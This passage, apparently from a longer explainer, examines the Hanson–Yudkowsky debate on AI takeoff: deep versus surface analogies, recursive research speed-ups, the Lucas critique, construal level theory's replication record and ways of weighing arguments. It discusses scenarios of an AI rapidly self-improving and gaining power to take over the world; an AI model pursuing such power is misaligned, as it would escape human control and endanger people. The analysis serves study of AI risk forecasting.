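Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and uses "recursive self-improvement" even where humans still do almost all the work. This broader usage drops Yudkowsky's sharp line between a protected meta level and an exposed one, but it lets researchers study the feedback while AI is gradually taking over the work, before a machine can redesign itself alone.

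## Surface analogies and deep causes

A forecaster can measure a trend accurately and still predict its future wrongly if its causes change. Yudkowsky expected the causes of most technology trends to change once AIs took over the research. He used "surface analogy" for a comparison in which someone extends an old pattern to a new case without checking whether its causes are still present. Hanson doubted that the label meant much.

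### The level-N criterion

Hanson kept asking what distinguished "deep" reasoning from "surface" reasoning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, answered that he became suspicious when someone was "generalizing a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes". Level N is what the forecaster extrapolates, and level N − 1 is what produces it. For example, Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. The transistor count is on level N, and the engineers who design the chips are on level N − 1.

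Whether a forecast is shallow therefore depends on what changes between the old cases and the new one. In 2008 Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015. He objected to extending the trend past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster, because all the data came from human engineers thinking at human speed. He did not object to forecasting by describing the engineers themselves and working out what faster ones would do. He also did not think a trend was safe just because its causes stayed the same. House prices had risen for years and then fallen without any great change in how the market worked.

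His example of Socrates and the hemlock shows that even deep causal explanations have limits. If the next drinker is an animal with different nerves, earlier human deaths may be a poor guide. A chemist who knows how the poison works can check whether it would harm the animal. But the chemist's knowledge comes from studying other molecules, so if the laws of chemistry changed, this prediction would be as shallow as one based on human deaths. Nobody expects those laws to change, so chemistry is a good level to reason from.

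Deeper levels of causal explanation are more stable but harder to calculate with. Yudkowsky told Hanson that atoms behaved the same way before and after life began, so someone could have reasoned about the first living things from atoms, but not from any earlier event. In practice, nobody could have done that calculation in much detail. A forecaster needs a level deep enough to still apply after the change and simple enough to calculate with.

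Forecasters can also check which causes have already varied while a trend held. Moore's Law continued through several kinds of hardware, which is good evidence that it does not depend on any one of them. We can't infer from this how faster engineers would affect the trend, because the engineers were human throughout. Hanson's series of growth modes is better evidence in this respect, since brains, food supplies and machinery all changed along the way. But it contains only three or four jumps, too few to show that the pattern will hold whatever causes the next one.

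One reader of the 2008 posts suggested that the outside view depends on exchangeability, the statistical term for cases whose order could be shuffled without changing your probabilities, as with balls drawn from one barrel. If you learn that the next ball comes from another barrel, you can no longer treat it as one more draw from the first. The level-N criterion is a way to notice when a new case is not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

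### Can an analogy be deep?

Hanson had already argued, with his hammer example, that calling a feature deep only means that it is relevant to some purpose. When Yudkowsky kept contrasting analogy with causal modeling, Hanson asked whether he had "completely failed to communicate". He saw analogy and causal modeling as two of many ways to reason with abstractions. He also replied that where one person sees a surface resemblance, someone who knows the right theory may see a shared causal structure. He had himself suggested causes for the pattern in his growth jumps, such as better ways of sharing innovations.

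The two positions are closer than they sound. An abstraction is relevant to predicting chip speeds after the engineers have changed only if it still holds after that change, which Yudkowsky's criterion also requires. Hanson wanted to establish relevance from an abstraction's record on other cases, while Yudkowsky wanted to do so by tracing causes.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's posts pointed him to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who had studied how people draw analogies. Gentner distinguished three kinds of similarity:

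- **Attributes**, which belong to one thing. The sun is large and hot.
- **Relations between things.** The planets go around the sun.
- **Relations between relations**, especially causal ones. The sun's pull *makes* the planets go around it.

According to the commenter, Gentner's experiments showed that children start by comparing attributes, then rely more on relations between things, and later use causal relations. An atom shares almost no attributes with the solar system, but physicists once compared the two because, in both, a central pull seemed to keep small bodies in orbit.

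Gentner's work supports Hanson's view that an analogy can be about causes. Saying that farming and industry both sped up growth compares attributes, while saying that people could copy the new methods, which spread the gains, describes a causal relation, and a forecaster can ask whether it would apply to AI. However, Gentner studied how people reason, and a causal analogy can still be wrong. For example, electrons don't orbit the nucleus the way planets orbit the sun. Physicists found the flaw in that analogy by working out how the forces would affect an electron, which would lose energy as it circled and fall into the nucleus.

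### Moore's Law when the researchers are computers

Yudkowsky worked through his clearest case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report. It grew out of a brief conversation in 2001 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's Law past the point where machines would have a billion times as much computing power as a human. Yudkowsky asked whether that made sense. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. If the trend came from the engineers, faster engineers should produce a faster trend. (He added that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot.)

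Suppose human researchers take 18 months to double the speed of computers, and then the researchers start running on computers. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the next in 9 months. The one after that takes 4.5 months, and so on. The total is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite.

This assumes that the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to better chips. If they benefit from every small improvement at once, the end comes sooner. Let S be their speed, starting at 1, and let t be the time in months. At human speed, S would grow at the rate S/T, where T = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Researchers who think S times as fast make the same progress S times as quickly:

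dS/dt = S × S/T = S²/T, so S = 1/(1 − t/T)

The speed doubles after 13 months and again after another 6.5, and it becomes infinite after about 26 months in total. Yudkowsky did not believe this literally, since physical limits would stop it. He thought that even if the details were wrong, the argument could still contain an important hint that research would go much faster.

Kurzweil also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as researchers became smarter. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, researchers working twice as fast as before would still finish it in 18 months, and Moore's Law would continue at its old pace.

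Yudkowsky answered with an argument from past progress. If each doubling had always taken twice as much work as the one before, the same human engineers would have needed 18 months for one doubling, 36 for the next and 72 for the one after. Progress would have slowed drastically long ago, but it had not. So chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AIs started doing the research, which would be a strange coincidence. He allowed that this might happen later, but expected big gains before then.

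This argument leaves out the number of engineers. Companies can keep progress steady as the work gets harder by hiring more people, and Yudkowsky himself wondered whether Intel had adjusted its research spending to meet the schedule the industry expected. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress therefore hid a large increase in difficulty, which weakens the argument from past progress.

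But the increase is still far too small to hold Moore's Law to its old pace. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the research, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips more than 30 million times denser. Spread evenly over those doublings, an 18-fold increase means about 12% more work for each one. Researchers whose speed doubled each time would still finish each doubling sooner than the last, and the whole series would take about 41 months instead of 36.

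Factories and experiments are a bigger obstacle, because they do not speed up when people think faster. Suppose they account for 3 of the original 18 months, a figure made up for illustration. Then no doubling can take less than 3 months, however fast the researchers become. The table compares the four assumptions.

| Assumption | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
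| Every doubling takes the same work | 18 months | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| Each takes 12% more work | 18 months | 10.1 | 5.7 | 3.2 | Infinite speed after about 41 months |
| Same work, but 3 months of it cannot speed up | 18 months | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | A doubling about every 3 months |
| Each takes twice the work | 18 months | 18 | 18 | 18 | A doubling every 18 months |

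Only the last row keeps the old trend, and it requires difficulty to rise much faster than it has in the past. That is good support for Yudkowsky's qualitative claim that progress would speed up, but the case for an explosion is weaker. In the third row, a short burst of acceleration settles into steady exponential growth six times as fast as before, which looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than like foom. The calculation also applies to either one project or a whole industry, so it does not help decide whether a single AI would outgrow the rest. Later models express the balance between progress and difficulty as a single number, the returns parameter r.

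### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky imagined someone who prefers the plain trend objecting that we can count transistors, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", and other hidden quantities might give entirely different answers. He replied with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought minds could in principle run a million times faster. In 20.9 hours, such minds would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He asked whether anyone would still expect them to take 18 months of our time to develop their next generation of chips.

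He connected the objection with the outside view and his own answer with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas warned that a relationship economists observe under one government policy may not hold under another. His example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. The pattern seemed to offer governments a choice between low unemployment and low inflation.

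Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose inflation equals the rate people expect, plus one percentage point for every point that unemployment is below 6%. While everyone expects 2% inflation, economists see 2% inflation when unemployment is 6%, and 4% inflation when unemployment is 4%. The central bank decides to accept 4% inflation permanently in return for more jobs. People soon expect 4% and build it into wages and prices. Keeping unemployment at 4% now produces 6% inflation, and then 8% once people expect 6%.

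The bank's data were accurate, but the bank extended the curve past a point where one of the curve's causes had changed. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, explain that people who look ahead base their decisions partly on what they expect policymakers to do. If policymakers visibly change how they behave, people's expectations should change too, along with any pattern that depended on those expectations.

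Lucas wanted economists to model things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, while still accounting for the old data. Yudkowsky wanted to treat Moore's Law the same way and find a relationship between research and chip design that would stay the same when the researchers changed. His rule is more respectable than some of his other ideas because Lucas's critique comes from economics, the field Hanson trusted, and economists had seen the problem it describes occur in a real economy.

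The Lucas critique shows that trends may break, but not which ones, in which direction, or how far. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examined what happened after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979. It found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that the change affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

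Yudkowsky therefore needed further arguments to conclude that growth would be faster than Hanson expected. Spare computing power could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Hanson's forecast was mainly about running more of them. Yudkowsky thought the other three options would yield more, since no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual work. Having more ways to use computing power should not lower the return on the best one, so leaving out those three would make Hanson's estimate too low.

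This is a fair argument about direction, but it gives little idea of size. Yudkowsky admitted he had little solid data on the returns. Among humans, for instance, brain size correlates with general intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. Hanson's forecast might also leave out things that would slow growth, such as waiting for factories. Yudkowsky's causal model gives a reason to expect the trend to bend upward, while Hanson's doubling times still rest on a handful of past jumps.

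### The 2021 dispute over deep knowledge

In September 2021 Yudkowsky defended this kind of reasoning again, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. They discussed expected utility theory, which describes an agent that gives each possible outcome a value, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought very capable AIs would come to plan roughly this way, which was partly why he expected them to be so dangerous. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

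Yudkowsky answered that deep theories seldom produce surprises of that kind, because people have usually noticed the obvious consequences already. Evolutionary theory predicts that humans will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. He also had only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans. He would have liked a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but without one he still had to reason from what was available.

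Ngo thought the lack of examples made the problem worse. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and he considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. He later compared the situation to being asked why fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money "flows" and markets can be "turbulent", but it is unclear whether this is a theory or just a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that probability theory does not make predictions the way a theory of gravity does, and that Ngo should ask whether real AIs would resemble the abstract agent. Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply.

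In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth offered the sort of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria turn some chemicals into others, often by several routes. Wentworth argued that if they use their resources efficiently, we should be able to give each chemical a "value" such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. He expected exceptions where the cell was doing something useful that the model had left out. But he said that if biologists investigated an exception and found no such use, it would count strongly against the theory. Ngo called this very useful. If the prediction were confirmed, someone would still have to show that a result about bacteria carried over to AI.

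Ngo also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in his early writing on self-improvement. AI had since made great progress without rewriting itself. Yudkowsky agreed that he had failed to foresee this, but did not think the abstraction was wrong. Researchers had made AI much more capable in a more boring way, by using far more computing power, before self-improvement became important. He distinguished making a wrong argument from making a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that a correct argument becomes incorrect if it depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will make its subject less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this. A forecaster can use the level-N criterion to notice that a known cause is about to change, but not that the model is missing a more important one.

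Yudkowsky gave other people credit for advance predictions. In another conversation with Ngo, he counted GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped build it. His reason was that Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it. The same standard should probably apply to Yudkowsky's own theory.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, went through Yudkowsky's old posts to find out what he meant by deep knowledge. Shimi concluded that it was a compressed account of which kinds of hypotheses turn out to be right, most useful for ruling things out. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it, and Shimi thought Yudkowsky rejected many AI safety proposals in the same way. On Shimi's reading, we can test a piece of deep knowledge by asking whether it is simple, whether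 much of what we already know follows from it, and whether it rules out a good share of the possibilities on new problems.

Yudkowsky's model for this was Einstein, who he thought had narrowed down the possible theories of gravity by reasoning before the decisive observations came in. A reader pointed out that Einstein had spent more than a year on a wrong approach. Einstein returned to the right one partly because his calculations did not match the orbit of Mercury. Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case, but still thought Einstein must have ruled out a huge number of theories by reasoning alone.

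One commenter on Shimi's post complained that outsiders could not check Yudkowsky's knowledge. To the commenter, Yudkowsky seemed to be saying that people could not understand until they had done the homework, and that he could not tell them what the homework was, which amounted to "Trust me." Shimi replied that checking was possible but took a great deal of work. Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they lacked the time to acquire those intuitions.

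If deep knowledge is best at ruling things out, outsiders can check what its owner has ruled out. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked AI designers who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it was parallel and complicated, like a brain. A computer chip, he wrote, does not add because its beads of solder resemble the beads on an abacus. He was right that sharing one property does not guarantee sharing another. But he also wrote that unless the network was as similar to human brains as they are to each other, people might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope it would walk. The leading AI systems now run on neural networks that are far less similar to brains than he required, so a researcher who had trusted the surface resemblance would have made a better bet than one who dismissed it.

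## Near and far thinking as a source of bias

In late November 2008 Hanson raised another doubt about foom. He had been reading about construal level theory, which describes how distance affects the way people picture, or "construe", an event. He suspected that people tell stories like Yudkowsky's about any remote future, whatever the evidence.

### Four kinds of distance

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the theory, summarized it in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They think that people think more abstractly about more distant things, and that abstract thinking in turn brings distant things to mind. They count four kinds of distance. An event can be far off in time or in space, involve people unlike ourselves, or be unlikely to happen. The theory puts all four on a common scale because each starts from oneself, here and now.

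People may think this way because abstract descriptions are more likely than concrete ones to still apply when circumstances change. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking someone to "play a CD", which only works where people have CDs, whereas a request to play some music makes sense almost anywhere.

In the first test, in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each action, people chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. In a later experiment on distance in space, students in New York watched a video and wrote about what they saw. They used more abstract language if they thought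 it was filmed in Florence rather than Manhattan.

In a third experiment, researchers told people they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of doing a picture task later, then gave them practice items made of fragmented pictures. The 5% group recognized the objects better, which the researchers took as a sign of more abstract thinking.

Hanson was most interested in how distance affected people's judgment. A 2008 article by Liberman and Trope reported that students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to take place later. People also preferred long shots when betting on the distant future, and they paid less attention to whether plans for it were practical.

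### Hanson's argument

In *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, Hanson sorted such findings into two clusters, which he later called near mode and far mode. (In his slogan "test near, apply far", the words instead refer to familiar and unfamiliar cases.) In near mode, people attend to themselves, practical details and local events that depart from the trend. In far mode, they attend to theories, trends, unlikely global events, grand values, and outsiders whose characters seem fixed. Thinking of one item in a cluster brings the others to mind. Hanson argued that the items in a cluster mostly cannot go together in reality, so people will tend to wrongly attribute far-mode features to the distant future.

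Hanson expected this to lead people to see history as an inevitable march toward a worldwide conflict with "an alien united them", and to make risky, overconfident plans to oppose it. They would neglect the prospect of trillions of quirky creatures, fairly similar to us, living mostly in peace in many local cultures. Hanson did not mention foom by name, but the first scenario resembles Yudkowsky's and the second resembles the society of ems that Hanson expected. He added that a bias toward seeing things a certain way doesn't mean they aren't that way, though he thought it should "give us pause".

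The argument works best against treating other people's belief in foom as evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who study the question would believe in foom if it were coming, and 20% if it were not. Meeting a believer should then triple your odds that foom is coming. If far thinking would lead 60% of them to believe in foom whether or not it were coming, meeting a believer should leave your odds unchanged, not lower them. The psychology also has no bearing on how much an AI could gain by rewriting its own code, which people still have to judge by examining the causal arguments.

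### Reversing a bias

Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson was trying to reverse stupidity. If people are biased toward a story with nine features, he wrote, we can't conclude that all nine are false. Denying the whole story only means that at least one part is false. So he rewrote Hanson's sentence to say that people neglect futures with *at least one* of the listed elements, such as trillions of beings, quirky beings, or beings who mostly get along. He admitted that this was less poetic but thought it gave a substantially different picture.

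Hanson replied that the bias seems to persist. Other things being equal, people keep adding compatible elements to a scenario, however many it already has. He acknowledged that the article reported no data directly testing this.

His reply helps his case somewhat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of nine independent features seems 70% likely to someone in far mode but is really 50% likely.

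| Future | How likely it seems | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| All nine far features | 4% | 0.2% |
| None of them | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| A mixture | 96% | 99.6% |

If the bias affects every feature, people underrate the complete opposite of the far story by a factor of about a hundred, which supports Hanson. But the opposite is still no more likely than the far story itself, which supports Yudkowsky. Nearly all the probability belongs to mixtures of the two, such as Shulman's scenario of a government taking control with ems.

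### Hanson's own forecast

Hanson's list of far-mode errors also includes relying too much on trends and neglecting details and variation. In one experiment he quoted, people thinking about a distant place gave more weight to the overall trend and less to local exceptions. This tendency counts against his own method of extending a worldwide pattern of growth to the next jump. Foom, by contrast, would be a local break with earlier trends, a kind of event Hanson had listed under near mode.

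Hanson could reply that he never trusted the trend very far. But overconfidence is also on his list, and he gave the most confident numerical estimate in the debate when he estimated the chance of foom. Both men were making abstract forecasts about a distant, hypothetical event, so if the psychology is right, both should have been less sure.

It is also hard to know what a forecaster should do about the bias. In research on the planning fallacy, people who imagined their plans in detail were still too optimistic, even though concrete detail ought to counteract far thinking.

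### Later uses of near and far

Hanson kept returning to the idea. In a 2012 post collected in *Our Thinking*, he applied it to how people combine evidence. He drew on experiments in which people who put together an offer tended to add up the value of its parts, while people who judged the offer tended to average them. Adding a $4 item to a package containing one $10 item raises the total to $14 but lowers the average to $7, so extra items could make an expensive package look cheap. Hanson interpreted adding as near thinking and averaging as far thinking.

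He guessed that the effect would be strongest in futurism. Distracted audiences would reward people who kept repeating one clear idea, while the most accurate forecasters would probably use hundreds of clues, many of them weak. This fits his complaint that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a few ideas of his own. However, the experiments were about how people judge offers and did not measure forecasting accuracy.

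Hanson also applied the theory to people's values in other posts. He wrote in *Near-Far Summary* that people are more idealistic in far mode, so their ideals favor far things over near ones. In 2014 he discussed a study in which people seemed moral when they rated the importance of various goals but selfish when they described in detail what pursuing their goals was like. By 2022 he was using far mode to explain why groups treat some things as sacred. If everyone views love or medicine from a mental distance, people who deal with it every day can see it the same way as people who rarely do.

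### The replication record

By the time Hanson wrote about the sacred, psychologists had begun to doubt the theory's central finding, that distance makes people think more abstractly. Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of this finding and found an average effect size of 0.475, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.475 times the typical spread within a group. This is about the usual effect size in social psychology.

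That average could be too high, because journals prefer positive results and small studies that found little may never have been published. To estimate the effect of any missing studies, Soderberg and colleagues added 39 hypothetical ones to make the lopsided pattern of published results symmetrical. This reduced the average to 0.299. They still stood by their original figure, partly because unreliable questionnaires would have made real effects look smaller.

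Alison Ledgerwood, one of the researchers behind that analysis, later thought it had probably overestimated the effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran a larger experiment and registered their analysis plan in advance. Students spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead. Among the 485 students analyzed, those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined a day ahead, an effect size of 0.276. The researchers also listed an unpublished 2009 study of 897 people that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

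Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) was much more doubtful, finding no credible evidence for the effect in the published literature. The post was also meant to predict the results of a planned replication in many laboratories.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) reported the results of that replication in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, each in one of four experiments. All four asked people to choose between concrete and abstract descriptions, as in the 1998 study. A positive effect is one that the theory predicts.

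| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | People | Effect | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 2,941 | 0.08 | 0.92, with 32 people |
| Space | A new apartment near your own city or a distant one | 2,973 | 0.04 | 0.55, with 68 people |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar to you | 2,926 | −0.27 | None suitable |
| Likelihood | A friend who has a 95% or 5% chance of getting a job and moving | 2,936 | 0.03 | None suitable |

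Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined tomorrow. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one imagining next year would think more abstractly about 52% of the time, whereas the original result implied about 74%.

The social result was in the wrong direction, apparently because the abstract descriptions were also more flattering. "Securing the house" sounds better than "putting a key in the lock", and people preferred flattering descriptions of someone like themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the social effect fell to almost exactly zero, and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

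Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the failed replication. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. They also reanalyzed some of the data and ran a new study, and both showed an effect of time. Some of their explanations fit the replication's results poorly. About 17% of participants could not correctly recall what the researchers had asked them to imagine, but excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08. The effects also did not differ noticeably between languages, as they probably would have if poor translations had hidden a strong effect. The defenders' criticism of the checks on whether the distances felt different is stronger, because participants rated a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in.

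Two more pieces of evidence go against the theory. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. Calderon and colleagues also cite a 2024 reanalysis of Soderberg's data, in which a newer correction for publication bias put the average effect near zero. However, Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that this method can pull real effects toward zero, so a figure near zero is not by itself evidence that there is no effect.

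Distance in time may therefore have a small effect on how abstractly people think, but there is little good evidence that the other three kinds of distance do. This weakens Hanson's argument, which requires each kind of far feature to bring the others strongly to mind. The multi-lab replication did not test whether distance makes people overconfident or fonder of long shots. Those findings could hold for some other reason, but abstract thinking can hardly explain them if distance barely changes how abstractly people think.

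Even the effect of time is uncertain over the time spans that matter for AI. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer gaps between the near and far dates, but they limited that comparison to gaps of a year or less because few studies had used longer ones. Hanson applied the theory to events that might be decades away.

In 2008 the theory looked like the kind of tested abstraction that Hanson recommended, because many experiments supported it. But most of those experiments were small. The studies that Calderon and colleagues reviewed had a median of about 70 people, and almost none could have reliably detected effects as small as the ones they found. A forecaster who borrows a concept from specialists therefore also needs to know how demanding their tests were.

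## Many weak arguments or one strong argument

Hanson guessed in 2012 that the most accurate forecasters combine hundreds of clues, many of them weak. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst there, soon made a fuller case for reasoning this way. Their ideas help explain why Hanson thought the case for foom was thin, while Yudkowsky thought it could hold without several of its parts.

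### Two ways to reach a conclusion

Sinick trained as a mathematician and used to look for one argument strong enough to settle a question. In *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*, he wrote that this had worked badly when he thought about AI risk, because new evidence kept forcing him to rethink the whole argument and his opinion kept changing (Sinick, 2013). He noticed that people with more reliable opinions relied on many weak, largely independent arguments, so a flaw in one did not make flaws in the others more likely.

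Sinick's example was the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a student's future earnings. He gave six reasons to believe it, including that such graduates earn more, that many well-paid jobs require math, and that this is the conventional wisdom. He could also object to each reason. For example, engineering graduates might have earned more whatever they had studied. If each objection has a 50% chance of defeating the reason it targets, and the objections are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Sinick was about 90% confident in the claim.

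This calculation is too generous, because an argument that survives its counterargument may still be weak. The six arguments also overlap. Sinick suspected that conventional wisdom came from the same earnings figures as his first argument.

Karnofsky drew a related distinction in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a problem, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts the resulting conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the problem from several perspectives and gives more weight to the more robust ones. A very uncertain perspective gets little weight, however dramatic its conclusion.

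Karnofsky took his example of sequence thinking from Hanson, who had listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson gave each a 50 to 80% chance, so the chance that all ten were true would be between 0.1% and 11%. Karnofsky pointed out that a single badly overestimated or forgotten step would make the result badly wrong. He thought cluster thinking usually led to better decisions, but preferred sequence thinking for finding and explaining new ideas.

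### What independence is worth

Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A weak argument might multiply the odds by 1.5. Ten independent arguments of this strength multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to 87%. If the ten largely repeat one another and have the combined strength of three independent ones, they multiply the odds by about 3.4, which raises the probability to only 27%.

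A single argument that multiplies the odds by 50 would raise the probability from 10% to 85%. If there is a 30% chance that a flaw makes the argument worthless, the probability is instead 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 62%.

| Evidence, starting from a 10% chance | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| Ten weak arguments, all independent | 87% |
| The same ten, worth only three independent ones | 27% |
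| The same ten, which all become worthless if one shared assumption is false (a 30% chance) | 64% |
| One strong argument, certainly sound | 85% |
| One strong argument with a 30% chance of being worthless | 62% |

A possible flaw limits how far a single argument can raise the probability. Even if the strong argument multiplied the odds by a million, the 30% chance that it was worthless would keep the probability at about 73%. Independent weak arguments are less vulnerable to flaws. If three of the ten turn out to be worthless, the other seven still give a probability of 65%. But they lose most of this advantage if they share an assumption, and they can provide much less support than the strong argument if they mostly repeat one another.

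Sinick thought this was the main way his method failed. In a comment, he imagined an investor who likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good, and impressive people are joining the field. The same bubble could have caused all four.

Forecasters also have to count the arguments on the other side. Ten in favor and six equally strong ones against would give only 36%. One reader objected that people can easily think of weak arguments for whatever they already believe. In *Some Clarifications Concerning My "Many Weak Arguments" Post*, Sinick called this a real weakness, but a smaller one than it first appears. Sinick also thought the physicist Roger Penrose's views on consciousness were very probably wrong, but gave them some credence because great physicists are often right. Yudkowsky similarly objected that it seemed possible to produce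 many weak arguments against Penrose too.

### Hanson's search for a core argument

On December 10, 2008, Hanson wrote in *What Core Argument?* that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but that there was not much there. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Hanson guessed that its abilities would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, about one every three hours. He thought hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would expect this.

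He was also unconvinced by Yudkowsky's math. Dozens of factors usually change together during growth, and several of them speed one another up. Yet the total usually grows exponentially, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other can easily show growth accelerating to infinity. A real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything working against it.

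Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either. Once an AI could keep improving itself, he expected it to improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it could develop nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. Hanson said he was measuring an AI's total capacity to do things, similar to economic output. An AI that could overpower roughly ten billion people would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it would presumably start with far less than one person's.

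Hanson's attention to many factors fits how he described his own thinking. A reader of Sinick's post quoted Hanson comparing himself with the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson said Caplan seemed to picture knowledge as a long metal chain fixed to a solid foundation at one end, while he himself pictured a hammock tied to hundreds of leaves, none of which he could trust much.

However, Hanson's claim that dozens of factors usually add up to steady growth is only one argument, even though it involves many factors. It relies on a history with only a few big jumps. He also cited specialists' opinions and the usual historical comparisons, but all this evidence came from a world in which humans did the research. If that was about to change, his arguments could all be wrong for the same reason, like those of Sinick's investor.

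### Separate routes to a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky had argued the day before, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, that his case did not depend on everything going a particular way. He tried to ask which futures were possible instead of picking one. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid giving a jury alternative motives, such as that the defendant killed for money, or out of jealousy, or for revenge. A list of alternatives sounds uncertain, but the chance that at least one is true is higher than the chance that any particular one is.

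Yudkowsky then reduced his case to three slogans, each short enough for a T-shirt:

- Computers get twice as powerful for the same money every 18 months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains.
- Human brains are only four times as big as chimpanzee brains, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much computing power.

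He called these "to some extent disjunctive", because any one of them might be enough to cause a hard takeoff. He did not find the slogans convincing by themselves, but he thought an argument that still makes sense as a slogan probably does not need every detail to be true.

The three routes are not very independent. The second and third both infer from chimpanzees that better or bigger brains bring large gains. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that an uneducated human alone might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If humans owe much of their power to culture, the second and third routes are less convincing. The first route also requires the returns to research to stay high beyond the human level, and nobody can infer that from chimpanzees. All three could fail if slow experiments or factories held back progress.

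Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three routes has a 20% chance of leading to a fast takeoff. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. But suppose they all require some condition that has a 25% chance of holding, and that each then independently has an 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 25%. Even if one works, a single project might not keep the gains, which was Hanson's main doubt.

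Yudkowsky combined these routes with his bold-sounding predictions about the speed of takeoff, which he called "antipredictions". He explained the idea with the example of a man who put his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Predicting that the man won't win is very safe, because we know how many combinations of balls there are and that they are equally likely. Nobody has a comparable list of equally likely speeds at which an AI might improve.

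### Carlsmith's six premises

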